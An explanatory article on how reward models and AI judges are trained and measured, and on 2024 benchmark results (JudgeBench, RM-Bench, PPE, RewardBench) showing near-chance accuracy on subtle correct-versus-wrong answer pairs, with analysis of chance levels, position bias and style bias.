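# Reward models and AI judges near chance on expert-hard comparisons

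## What are reward models and AI judges, and what is chance level?

Reward models and AI judges are language models that compare answers to a question and indicate which is better. In 2024, researchers found that strong ones did little better than guessing when one answer was correct and the other subtly wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged hard pairs only slightly better than chance. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that the top-ranked reward model's accuracy fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the wrong answer was formatted more attractively.

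AI development relies heavily on these verdicts. Human judgments of model answers are slow and expensive to collect at scale, so developers have other models do most of the judging. This works on difficult material only if those models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The method became widely known through InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same request from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team then trained a reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. Finally, they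 used reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely, to train the language model to give answers that scored well. The model being trained in this step is called the policy.

The link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, for every pair,

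loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

The loss function subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, converts the difference into a probability, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4.48 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

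A reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into the score. It reads the answer and produces the score in one pass, so it can't write out any reasoning first.

The loss has no term for correctness. The model learns which answers the labellers preferred, and those preferences are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. Developers can also train on pairs in which one answer is known to be right and the other wrong. Lambert notes that this produces the same kind of model with the same loss. "Chosen" then means the correct answer rather than the preferred one.

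### Judges and verifiers

An AI judge gives its verdict in words. The simplest kind needs no special training, only a prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, which prompts a language model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers, weighing qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth and disregarding the answers' order and length. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for the first answer, the second, or a tie. Strong models judging this way agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That result did much to make AI judges respectable, but it measures agreement with people's preferences between chatbot answers, which is different from judging whether a proof is correct.

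*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes judges that read one answer, two, or a longer list, and that return scores, a ranking or a selection. Some developers fine-tune judges on preference data, which makes them more like reward models. But a standard reward model scores each answer alone and gives no reasons, while a pairwise judge reads both answers together and can comment on them before deciding.

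A verifier instead marks a single answer correct or incorrect, usually by checking it against something outside the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, groups common verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers match the final result against a key. Execution-based checkers run the answer, such as a program that must pass unit tests or a formal proof that must pass a proof checker like Lean. Others are language models that read the answer alongside a reference.

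A reward model scores one answer above another even when both are wrong, whereas a good verifier rejects both. Setting a cut-off score and accepting every answer above it turns a reward model into a verifier. Verifiers that are ordinary software can also be unreliable. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

### Chance level and expert-hard pairs

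Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward model or AI judge ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model gives each answer a separate score *r*, and the pair counts as correct when *r*(correct) > *r*(incorrect).

If a reward model's scores carry no information about correctness, either answer in a pair is equally likely to score higher. Exact ties between decimal scores are rare, so the model ranks the correct answer higher on about half the pairs, which makes its chance level 50%. The order of the answers doesn't matter because the model scores each one separately. For judges that read both answers in one prompt, a stricter scoring rule that uses both orders of each pair puts chance level below 50%.

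A model can score 50% without behaving randomly. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, but it will score about 50% when length is unrelated to correctness, and well below 50% when the wrong answers are the longer ones. Scores also vary by chance. On 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench, a guesser with a 50% chance on each pair would score between 45% and 55% about 19 times in 20.

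A comparison is expert-hard when the question is hard, both answers look competent, and the error in the wrong one is small. Most comparisons are easier than this. Liu and colleagues complain that earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style.

Liu and colleagues give an example of two answers that differ by one word. Both are about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat, shut in a box with a radioactive atom, counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which is a link between particles. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

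Pairwise accuracy counts that 0.01 gap as a success. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, it amounts to a 50.25% probability that the correct answer is better, which is barely above chance. A third answer repeated the mistake, added a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. It beat the correct answer by eighteen times the margin by which the correct answer had beaten the shorter wrong one.

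Anyone with a physics textbook can settle the cat example, where the error is one wrong word. In a solution to a competition mathematics problem, the error might be one forgotten case halfway down the page, and finding it can take as much work as solving the problem.

### Where the verdicts go, and where labels run out

The highest-stakes use of reward models and AI judges is reinforcement learning. The policy generates several answers to a question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In chat, the reward has typically come from a model of human preferences, while in mathematics and code it has come from a verifier. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method for open-ended tasks. Developers write a rubric, or list of explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each criterion, and a program combines the results into one reward. This extends training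 to tasks that have no answer key, but the reward then depends heavily on the judge.

Developers also use the same verdicts to choose among samples. A model answers a question many times, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. More samples make it more likely that at least one is right, but the selector still has to identify it, and a selector at chance level does no better than picking a sample at random. Finally, evaluations use a judge's verdicts to score a new model or rank two models against each other.

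Training a judge and testing whether it works both require correct labels, and the usual sources of labels all become less reliable on hard problems. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers under time pressure cannot reliably check intricate proofs or code, and may favour whichever answer seems more plausible or is longer. A reward model trained on such choices would learn the same bias.

Automatic checks have a similar problem. Answer-matching rules recognize between 86% and 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected. They also cite a model-based verifier that, without reference answers, wrongly rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. For code, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect unit tests to cover less of what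 matters as tasks get harder, until passing a test has almost nothing to do with being correct, though that last step is a forecast rather than a measurement. Proof checkers are more reliable, but they certify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

Tests of judges have the same limitation, because the tester must already know the answer to mark a judge right or wrong. The benchmarks therefore draw on exam questions, programming contests and similar material with known solutions. People worry about how judges perform on problems that nobody has solved yet, where the evidence is necessarily indirect.

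### Two error rates and Youden's index

Pairwise accuracy suits models that rank answers, but a verifier accepts or rejects one answer at a time, so evaluating it requires two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Youden's index, *J*, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Rad and colleagues use it to measure how much a model can learn from a reward. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1 and an uninformative one has *J* = 0. A verifier with *J* below 0 is misleading, because it accepts incorrect answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

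The three measured rows below use error rates from Gupta and Joshi. The other rows are illustrations.

| Verifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 problems | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 problems | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
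| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Misleading verifier | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |

AceMath-7B-RM was tested on a different set of answers, in which the wrong ones were artificially corrupted, so its row is not strictly comparable with the other two measured rows. Its *J* is still similar to the language model's, though the two make opposite kinds of errors. The reward model rejects two in five correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones, while the language model accepts a third of the wrong answers.

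The share of answers that a verifier classifies correctly is a misleading measure on hard prompts, which the policy rarely answers correctly, because it makes useless verifiers look good. If 5% of the answers are right, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate but has a *J* of 0. The language model in the table looks respectable by comparison, but if its error rates stayed the same on such a prompt, out of 1,000 answers it would accept 42 of the 50 correct ones and 319 of the 950 wrong ones. Only about 12% of the answers it accepted would be right.

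If a verifier judges the correct and incorrect answers in a pair separately, and we choose the one it accepts, or pick at random when it accepts both or neither, its pairwise accuracy is exactly ½ + *J*/2. A pairwise accuracy of 50% therefore corresponds to a *J* of 0, 55% to 0.1, and 75% to 0.5. For a reward model, this conversion is only a rough guide because *J* depends on the chosen cut-off score.

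*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that *J* also matters in evaluation. When a judge marks answers one by one, its expected score for a model is *J* times the model's true accuracy, plus the judge's false positive rate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that *J* is 0.6. A model that improves from 50% to 70% will appear to go from 60% to 72%, because the judge inflates scores most for weak models. If the judge's error rates are known, this bias can be corrected by subtracting the false positive rate from the score and dividing by *J*. But as *J* approaches zero, the division magnifies sampling error, and at zero the expected score is the same however good the model is.

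## What did the near-chance tests find?

The near-chance results date from 2024. They came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open reward models of that year, which are several generations behind what developers use at the end of 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses the JudgeBench and RM-Bench tests to compare new reward models.

### How JudgeBench produces hard pairs

Tan and colleagues guessed that if a language model only sometimes gets a question right, it will probably also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To get expert-hard pairs, they took questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and checked every answer. They threw out the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and from each remaining question they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

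Most questions do not pass this filter. For general knowledge, the team sampled five answers to each of 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. Only 347 questions produced both right and wrong answers. The team kept 11 from each of 14 subjects, which gave 154 pairs. LiveBench supplied 98 reasoning pairs, including logic puzzles, and 56 mathematics pairs, including competition problems. It releases new questions every month so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. The last 42 pairs are programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, for a total of 350.

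Because one model wrote both answers, a judge cannot succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model. It cannot rely on length either, because the correct answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561. The drawback is that the pairs are especially hard for GPT-4o itself.

The automatic checking nearly introduced another shortcut. The team told GPT-4o to finish each multiple-choice answer by writing its chosen letter five times. On one question about jaw muscles, it picked the right option but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", so the checker marked the answer wrong. A pair built on that answer would have tested whether judges notice a typing error. To prevent this, the team also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and dropped any on which the two methods disagreed.

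### The scores on JudgeBench

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge or reward model got right. The first five rows are AI judges and the last five are reward models.

| Judge or reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, longer prompt | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
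| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, longer prompt | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, longer prompt | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, longer prompt | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
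| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 56.5 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

The AI judges had to pick the correct answer in both presentation orders, so their chance level is below the reward models' 50%. The judges' results in the first five rows are therefore somewhat better than they look beside the reward models' results in the last five.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o only had to name the better answer. With the longer prompt, from the chatbot evaluation Arena-Hard, the judge had to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct their mistakes and then decide. GPT-4o scored about six points higher with the longer prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the ordinary chat models, but models that reason at length before answering did better.

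Tan and colleagues describe models like GPT-4o as "slightly better than random guessing" overall, but accuracy varied widely between categories. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o judged three quarters of the mathematics pairs correctly but only half of the knowledge pairs. Knowledge and reasoning make up 252 of the 350 pairs, so they largely determine the overall score. That score would have been higher if JudgeBench had included a larger share of mathematics pairs.

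The team also tested ten judges that other developers had fine-tuned, and eight of them scored between 13% and 40%. Much of the shortfall comes from judges that gave no usable verdict. PandaLM, the lowest scorer, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. PandaLM and the JudgeLM family of judges could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the team had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. One version of another judge, Prometheus 2, gave no readable verdict about a third of the time and instead produced outputs such as "10/10" or "Neither A nor B". Such failures are weak evidence of whether a judge can find a subtle error. The other two judges, which the developer Skywork had built from Llama 3.1 models, scored 53.4% and 57.4%, beating the same Llama models given the longer prompt by 13 and 5 points.

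The five reward models are a better test of the near-chance claim, because a reward model always returns a score. They got between 59% and 64% of pairs right. Random guessing would rarely exceed 55% on 350 pairs, so all five models' scores carried some information about correctness. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and some of these reward models are very small. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a specialised weak model can judge a stronger one, although 60% accuracy is not very good.

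The reward models did worse on coding, where four of the five scored exactly 50%, or 21 of 42 pairs. The small sample makes such a coincidence likely. Guessing on 42 pairs can produce scores from about 35% to 65%, so the coding results can't distinguish a useless reward model from a mildly useful one. Results from the larger categories are more reliable. When the team expanded the knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770, GPT-4o's score moved from 50.6% to 46.5%, and the ranking of the six models they checked stayed the same.

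### Why the same models looked excellent on RewardBench

These scores surprised people because the same reward models had been close to perfect on an earlier test. That test, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), became the standard leaderboard for reward models. Its reasoning section has 447 mathematics pairs, each with a reference solution and an incorrect solution from a language model, and 984 coding pairs, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The best reward model in the paper's results, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, reached 97.3%, where chance is 50%.

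*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the two Skywork reward models in the table above scored 96.2% and 96.1% on this section. On JudgeBench they scored 62.3% and 64.3%. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 94.5% on the RewardBench pairs, according to *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), and 59.4% on JudgeBench.

The high scores have at least two possible explanations other than skill at judging mathematics. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination. RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a public dataset that developers often use to train reward models, so the models may have already seen the test material. The other explanation is style. *AceMath* (2024) points out that people write shorter solutions than language models do, so a reward model could pick the human's solution without checking any mathematics. *Skywork-Reward* itself concedes that high RewardBench scores may reflect overfitting, which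 means fitting the test rather than getting better at the task.

Kim and colleagues' RewardMATH test removes the style clue. It replaces the human solution with a rewrite by GPT-4 and sets it against nine incorrect solutions from language models. *AceMath* reports that most reward models then picked the correct solution about 30% of the time or less, where guessing would give 10%. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width, picking the right solution out of ten 30% of the time is roughly equivalent to judging 73% of pairs correctly. So reward models had some ability to judge mathematics, but much less than a score above 95% suggests.

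### RM-Bench and the effect of style

RM-Bench has 1,327 questions covering mathematics, coding, factual chat and safety. Liu and colleagues took the mathematics and coding questions from much the same pool as RewardBench but replaced the answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question repeatedly, checked the results against an answer key or unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For the chat questions, they had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. The safety questions test whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and a helpful answer to a needless refusal.

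One of the coding questions shows how small the errors can be. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, incorrectly described as rounding halves away from zero. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the program returns 14 for 14.5. The code is short and tidy, and it works on nearly every input.

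Each answer then comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual style, which is long and full of Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. The team had GPT-4o remove the markup to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per question. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the incorrect answer does. In chat, concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while incorrect answers with full formatting average 489.

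Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score, 70.1%, of the nearly 40 reward models the team tested. Chance is 50% in every cell of this table.

| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Coding | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Average | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

The widely quoted figure of 46.6% averages two very different results. On safety, style had little effect on the reward model's accuracy, probably because a refusal and a harmful answer look nothing alike. On the other three categories, its hard accuracy averaged 31%, far below the 50% expected by chance. When the wrong solution to a math problem had the better formatting, the reward model scored it higher 72% of the time.

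A reward model can score low on hard comparisons even when it detects the errors, because it may give more weight to formatting. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that the team used as a reward model, had the opposite bias. It tended to score plainer answers higher, so it got 69.4% on hard comparisons and only 57.5% on easy ones. This does not show that SOLAR was better at finding subtle errors, since its score on normal comparisons was seven points lower than Skywork's.

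On the normal comparisons, which are the cleaner measure, accuracy varied by subject. Skywork's model judged 80% of chat pairs correctly, 66% of mathematics pairs and 57% of coding pairs. All 36 models in the team's full results scored between 48% and 61% on coding pairs with matching styles. This is the strongest near-chance result in either benchmark, because neither the style of the answers nor the order in which a judge reads them can explain it.

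It also helps to explain the RewardBench scores. Both tests draw their coding questions from the same collection, HumanEvalPack, so RewardBench must have been easy because of its answers, not because the questions were familiar. Perhaps the reward models had been trained on those answers, or RewardBench's bugs were easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes.

### Do other tests agree?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its correctness part resembles JudgeBench. For each of four models, none of them GPT-4o, they sampled 32 answers per question and paired the model's correct answers with its incorrect ones. They discarded most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. Judges saw each pair once, in random order, so chance is 50% for both AI judges and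 reward models.

The scores again depended on the subject. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, all 15 judges and reward models scored between 53% and 63%. They scored between 63% and 86% on MATH, which has competition problems, and between 54% and 81% on MMLU-Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 86% of the MATH pairs right and 63% of the GPQA pairs. Its gap between subjects was smaller on JudgeBench, where it scored 66% on mathematics and 62% on knowledge.

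GPQA and the knowledge pairs in JudgeBench use multiple-choice questions, so a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. Frick and colleagues set a 10% cut-off to remove answers that reach the right option through nonsensical reasoning, but they relaxed it for tests with few options. When the reasoning in both answers is bad and one is correct by luck, a judge that reads the reasoning has little basis for choosing between them. Such pairs may account for some of the near-chance performance on these questions.

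Coding scores in PPE do not have this problem, since unit tests decide which programs are correct. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python tasks, most judges and reward models scored between 44% and 62%. A baseline that always chooses the longer answer scored 31%, so always choosing the shorter one would have scored about 69%. Only one of the 15 judges and reward models, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, beat that, with 74%. Its developers had trained it on data meant to remove biases such as a preference for longer answers. On RM-Bench's coding pairs with matching styles, the same model scored 54%. Its advantage on MBPP-Plus probably came largely from avoiding the bias toward longer answers, and it was probably no better than the others at judging code.

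A later test gave a more favourable result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one correct answer among four, so chance was 25%. Strong reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but the best still averaged between 70% and 85%. The questions are mostly real requests from chatbot users, and many of the errors in the wrong answers are not subtle. For example, one wrong answer calls a triangle obtuse on the grounds that 80° is greater than 90°. Reward models were weakest at judging whether an answer followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Most of the top models scored between 35% and 55% in that area.

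Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B appears in all of these tests, so its scores show how much the result depends on the material.

| Test | Chance level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | 50% | 96.2% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 25% | 62.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 25% | 42.5% |
| PPE, MATH | 50% | 70% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics, same style | 50% | 65.9% |
| JudgeBench, all pairs | 50% | 62.3% |
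| PPE, GPQA | 50% | 57% |
| RM-Bench, coding, same style | 50% | 56.9% |
| PPE, MBPP-Plus | 50% | 52% |
| JudgeBench, coding | 50% | 50.0% |
| RM-Bench, all hard comparisons | 50% | 46.6% |

With the same bell-curve conversion as before, the two RewardBench 2 scores correspond to judging about 81% and 66% of pairs correctly. The three coding scores near the bottom come from different question sets. GPT-4o wrote the answers in JudgeBench and RM-Bench, but four other models wrote those in PPE, so the low coding scores are not limited to GPT-4o's answers. But in mathematics, this reward model was clearly better than chance on four separate tests, except when the wrong answer had the more attractive formatting.

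The older RewardBench still separated better reward models from worse ones, although it exaggerated how good they were. When Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models on several tests, RewardBench put them in almost the same order as RM-Bench did, with a correlation of 0.98. RewardBench agreed less closely with RewardBench 2 on reward models from other developers, which fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

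Ordinary reward models, which produce no written reasoning, have also improved since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes its gains mainly to better training data. Its 4-billion-parameter model, half the size of the 2024 model in the table, scores 84.7% on RM-Bench's normal comparisons and 67.9% on the hard ones. The below-chance result on hard comparisons therefore lasted less than a year, although the newer model still scores the better-formatted wrong answer higher about a third of the time.

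## How much of the result comes from the way accuracy is measured?

GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench, where a judge guessing at random would score about 25% under the benchmark's scoring rule. Tan and colleagues compare all their results with 50%, which is the right baseline for reward models but too high for most AI judges. This mismatch explains more of the near-chance result than any other feature of the measurement. Sample size, the selection of pairs, formatting, faulty answer keys and prompt wording also matter, though some of them make judges look better.

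### Chance levels when a judge sees each pair twice

AI judges often prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. A test that ignores this bias can badly mismeasure a judge's accuracy. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier version of its benchmark, since withdrawn, in which the correct answer came first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have had a perfect score.

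Tan and colleagues avoid this by showing the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders, because a judge that changes its pick is either guessing or unable to tell the answers apart reliably. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes this measure as standard practice.

If the judge can't call a tie, every pair ends in one of three ways. The judge is right in both orders (a share *c* of the pairs), wrong in both orders (*w*), or contradicts itself (*f*). The three shares add up to 1, and the both-orders score is *c*. A judge with no information about correctness will be right as often as it is wrong on the pairs where it sticks to its verdict, so *c* equals *w*, and its expected score is

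chance level = (1 − *f*)/2.

| Judge with no information about correctness | Contradictory pairs | Expected score, one order | Expected score, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an arbitrary choice and sticks to it | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a fresh coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A reward model belongs in the top row because swapping the answers cannot change its scores, but an AI judge belongs there only if the order of the answers has no effect on its judgments.

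Mistral-7B, a small open model, nearly matches the bottom row. When Tan and colleagues gave it the plain prompt, it picked the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.4%. We can learn almost nothing from a score that low about whether the model can spot an error.

Allowing ties changes the score a judge would get by chance. The longer JudgeBench prompt lets a judge call a tie, and a correct verdict in one order plus a tie in the other counts as correct. A guesser that chose the first answer, the second answer and a tie equally often would score 33%, while one that always called a tie would score 0%. Mistral-7B came close to always calling a tie with this prompt, with 618 ties and a score of 6.6%. *mimeo* (2026) similarly notes that once ties are possible, how often a judge would agree with itself by chance after a swap depends on how often it uses each verdict. Some of GPT-4o's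 six-point gain from the longer prompt may therefore have come from doubtful pairs on which it called one tie instead of contradicting itself.

### What a score of 51% can mean

A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its average accuracy over the two orders is therefore the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which it contradicts itself. GPT-4o's published score with the plain prompt, 50.9%, counts only the first share, so its average accuracy could be anywhere from near chance to about 75%. If it never contradicted itself, its average accuracy was also 50.9%. If all its failures were contradictions, its average accuracy was 50.9% plus half of 49.1%, or 75.4%.

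Even a few contradictions would be enough to rule out guessing. If GPT-4o contradicted itself on one pair in ten, it would have been right twice on 178 pairs and wrong twice on 137. An uninformed judge would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

Contradictions are usually more common than that. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdicts on JudgeBench when the answers swapped places. The median rate was 17%, and the rate for GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, was 38%. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0% in Tan and colleagues' test. If it contradicted itself as often there, its accuracy averaged across the two answer orders was about 69%, and an uninformed judge with the same contradiction rate would have scored 31%. Norman and colleagues also tested judges by showing them each pair only once and excluding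 ties from the accuracy figure. GPT-4o-mini got 67.6% right this way and GPT-4o got 66.7%. Their prompt was different, so these figures are not exact corrections to the earlier scores, but both are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

For a few judges, the available data can separate contradictions from consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report contradiction rates for the two Skywork judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed all 350 pairs in both orders to GPT-4.1 mini and to JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. The table's last column gives the score an uninformed judge with the same contradiction rate would get.

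| Judge | Right in both orders | Contradictory | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy | Uninformed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork judge, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Skywork judge, 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% | 24.3% | 66.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 50% | 28.3% | about 22% | 64.0% | 35.9% |
| JEV | 74.0% | 11.1% | 14.9% | 79.6% | 44.4% |

The approximate figures for GPT-4.1 mini come from subtracting half its contradiction rate from its 64.0% accuracy when each pair was shown once, with the two responses in random order. Under JudgeBench's rule, its accuracy would have looked close to chance.

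The rule also distorts comparisons between judges and reward models. Skywork's 8B judge had an average accuracy of 62.9%, close to the 62.3% scored by its 8B reward model, which was built from the same Llama model. Under the rule, however, the judge scored only 53.4%. That nine-point gap seems to support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that reward models generally outperform AI judges, but it comes entirely from contradictions, which a reward model cannot produce.

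The right accuracy figure depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. Average accuracy applies if the developer shows the judge each pair once, in random order. Checking both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts gives higher accuracy on fewer pairs. The 8B judge, for example, would be about 66% accurate on the four fifths of pairs it kept. Both-orders accuracy is a reasonable measure of how often a judge gives a dependable correct verdict, as long as it isn't compared with 50%.

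### Why judges contradict themselves

A judge might contradict itself because its verdicts are random or because they depend on the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested these causes separately in four small open models. With random sampling turned off, no verdict changed when the models judged 100 JudgeBench pairs again in the same order. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. On a larger set of 534 pairs, one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, contradicted itself 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, even though its verdicts were repeatable.

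Judges also contradict themselves when developers leave random sampling on. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time when the same prompt was repeated at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes a model's choice of words fairly random. Tan and colleagues set the temperature to zero for nearly all their judges, so those judges' contradictions come mainly from the order of the answers.

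Position bias affects verdicts most when a judge rates the two answers almost equally. A judge that adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first will contradict itself after a swap only on pairs whose scores would otherwise differ by less than the bonus. JEV behaves roughly like this, although it has no consistent preference for either position. On the JudgeBench and RewardBench pairs together, Li and colleagues found that JEV changed its verdict after a swap on 46% of the pairs where its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9. Some judges fit this pattern less well. When Qwen3.5 27B reversed its verdict, it had been at least 90% confident 70% of the time.

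Contradictions are partly a sign that the pairs are hard. Norman and colleagues found a median contradiction rate of 9% on MT-Bench, which consists of chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench. It would be equally misleading to treat every contradiction as an artefact or as a confident mistake.

### How much sampling error explains

On 350 pairs, the 95% interval around GPT-4o's score of 50.9% runs from about 46% to 56%. Sampling error adds much less uncertainty than how the score is calculated, since average accuracy could be anywhere between 51% and 75%.

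The coding category has only 42 pairs, so GPT-4o's score of 61.9% is compatible with a true accuracy between 47% and 77%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 26.2% is compatible with 13% to 40%, which includes the 25% expected from coin flips but not 50%. These ranges are too wide to justify ranking judges by their coding scores. The five reward models' overall scores lie within five points of each other, which is too close to justify ranking them.

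The main finding holds in larger samples. On the expanded set of 770 knowledge pairs, GPT-4o's 46.5% has a confidence interval of about 43% to 50%. On RM-Bench's 228 coding questions, Skywork scored 56.9% when the answers had matching styles. If each question counts as a single observation, the interval is roughly 50% to 63%. Guessing does score 50% on this test, so Skywork, the best reward model of 2024, was only just distinguishable from guessing on code.

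### Pairs on which the generator was inconsistent

JudgeBench's filter removes the questions that the answering model always got right, so the scores underestimate how well a judge would do on a typical mix of questions. The filter also removes the questions the model always got wrong, which no pairwise score can include. A judge with the same misconceptions as the model might do especially badly on those questions.

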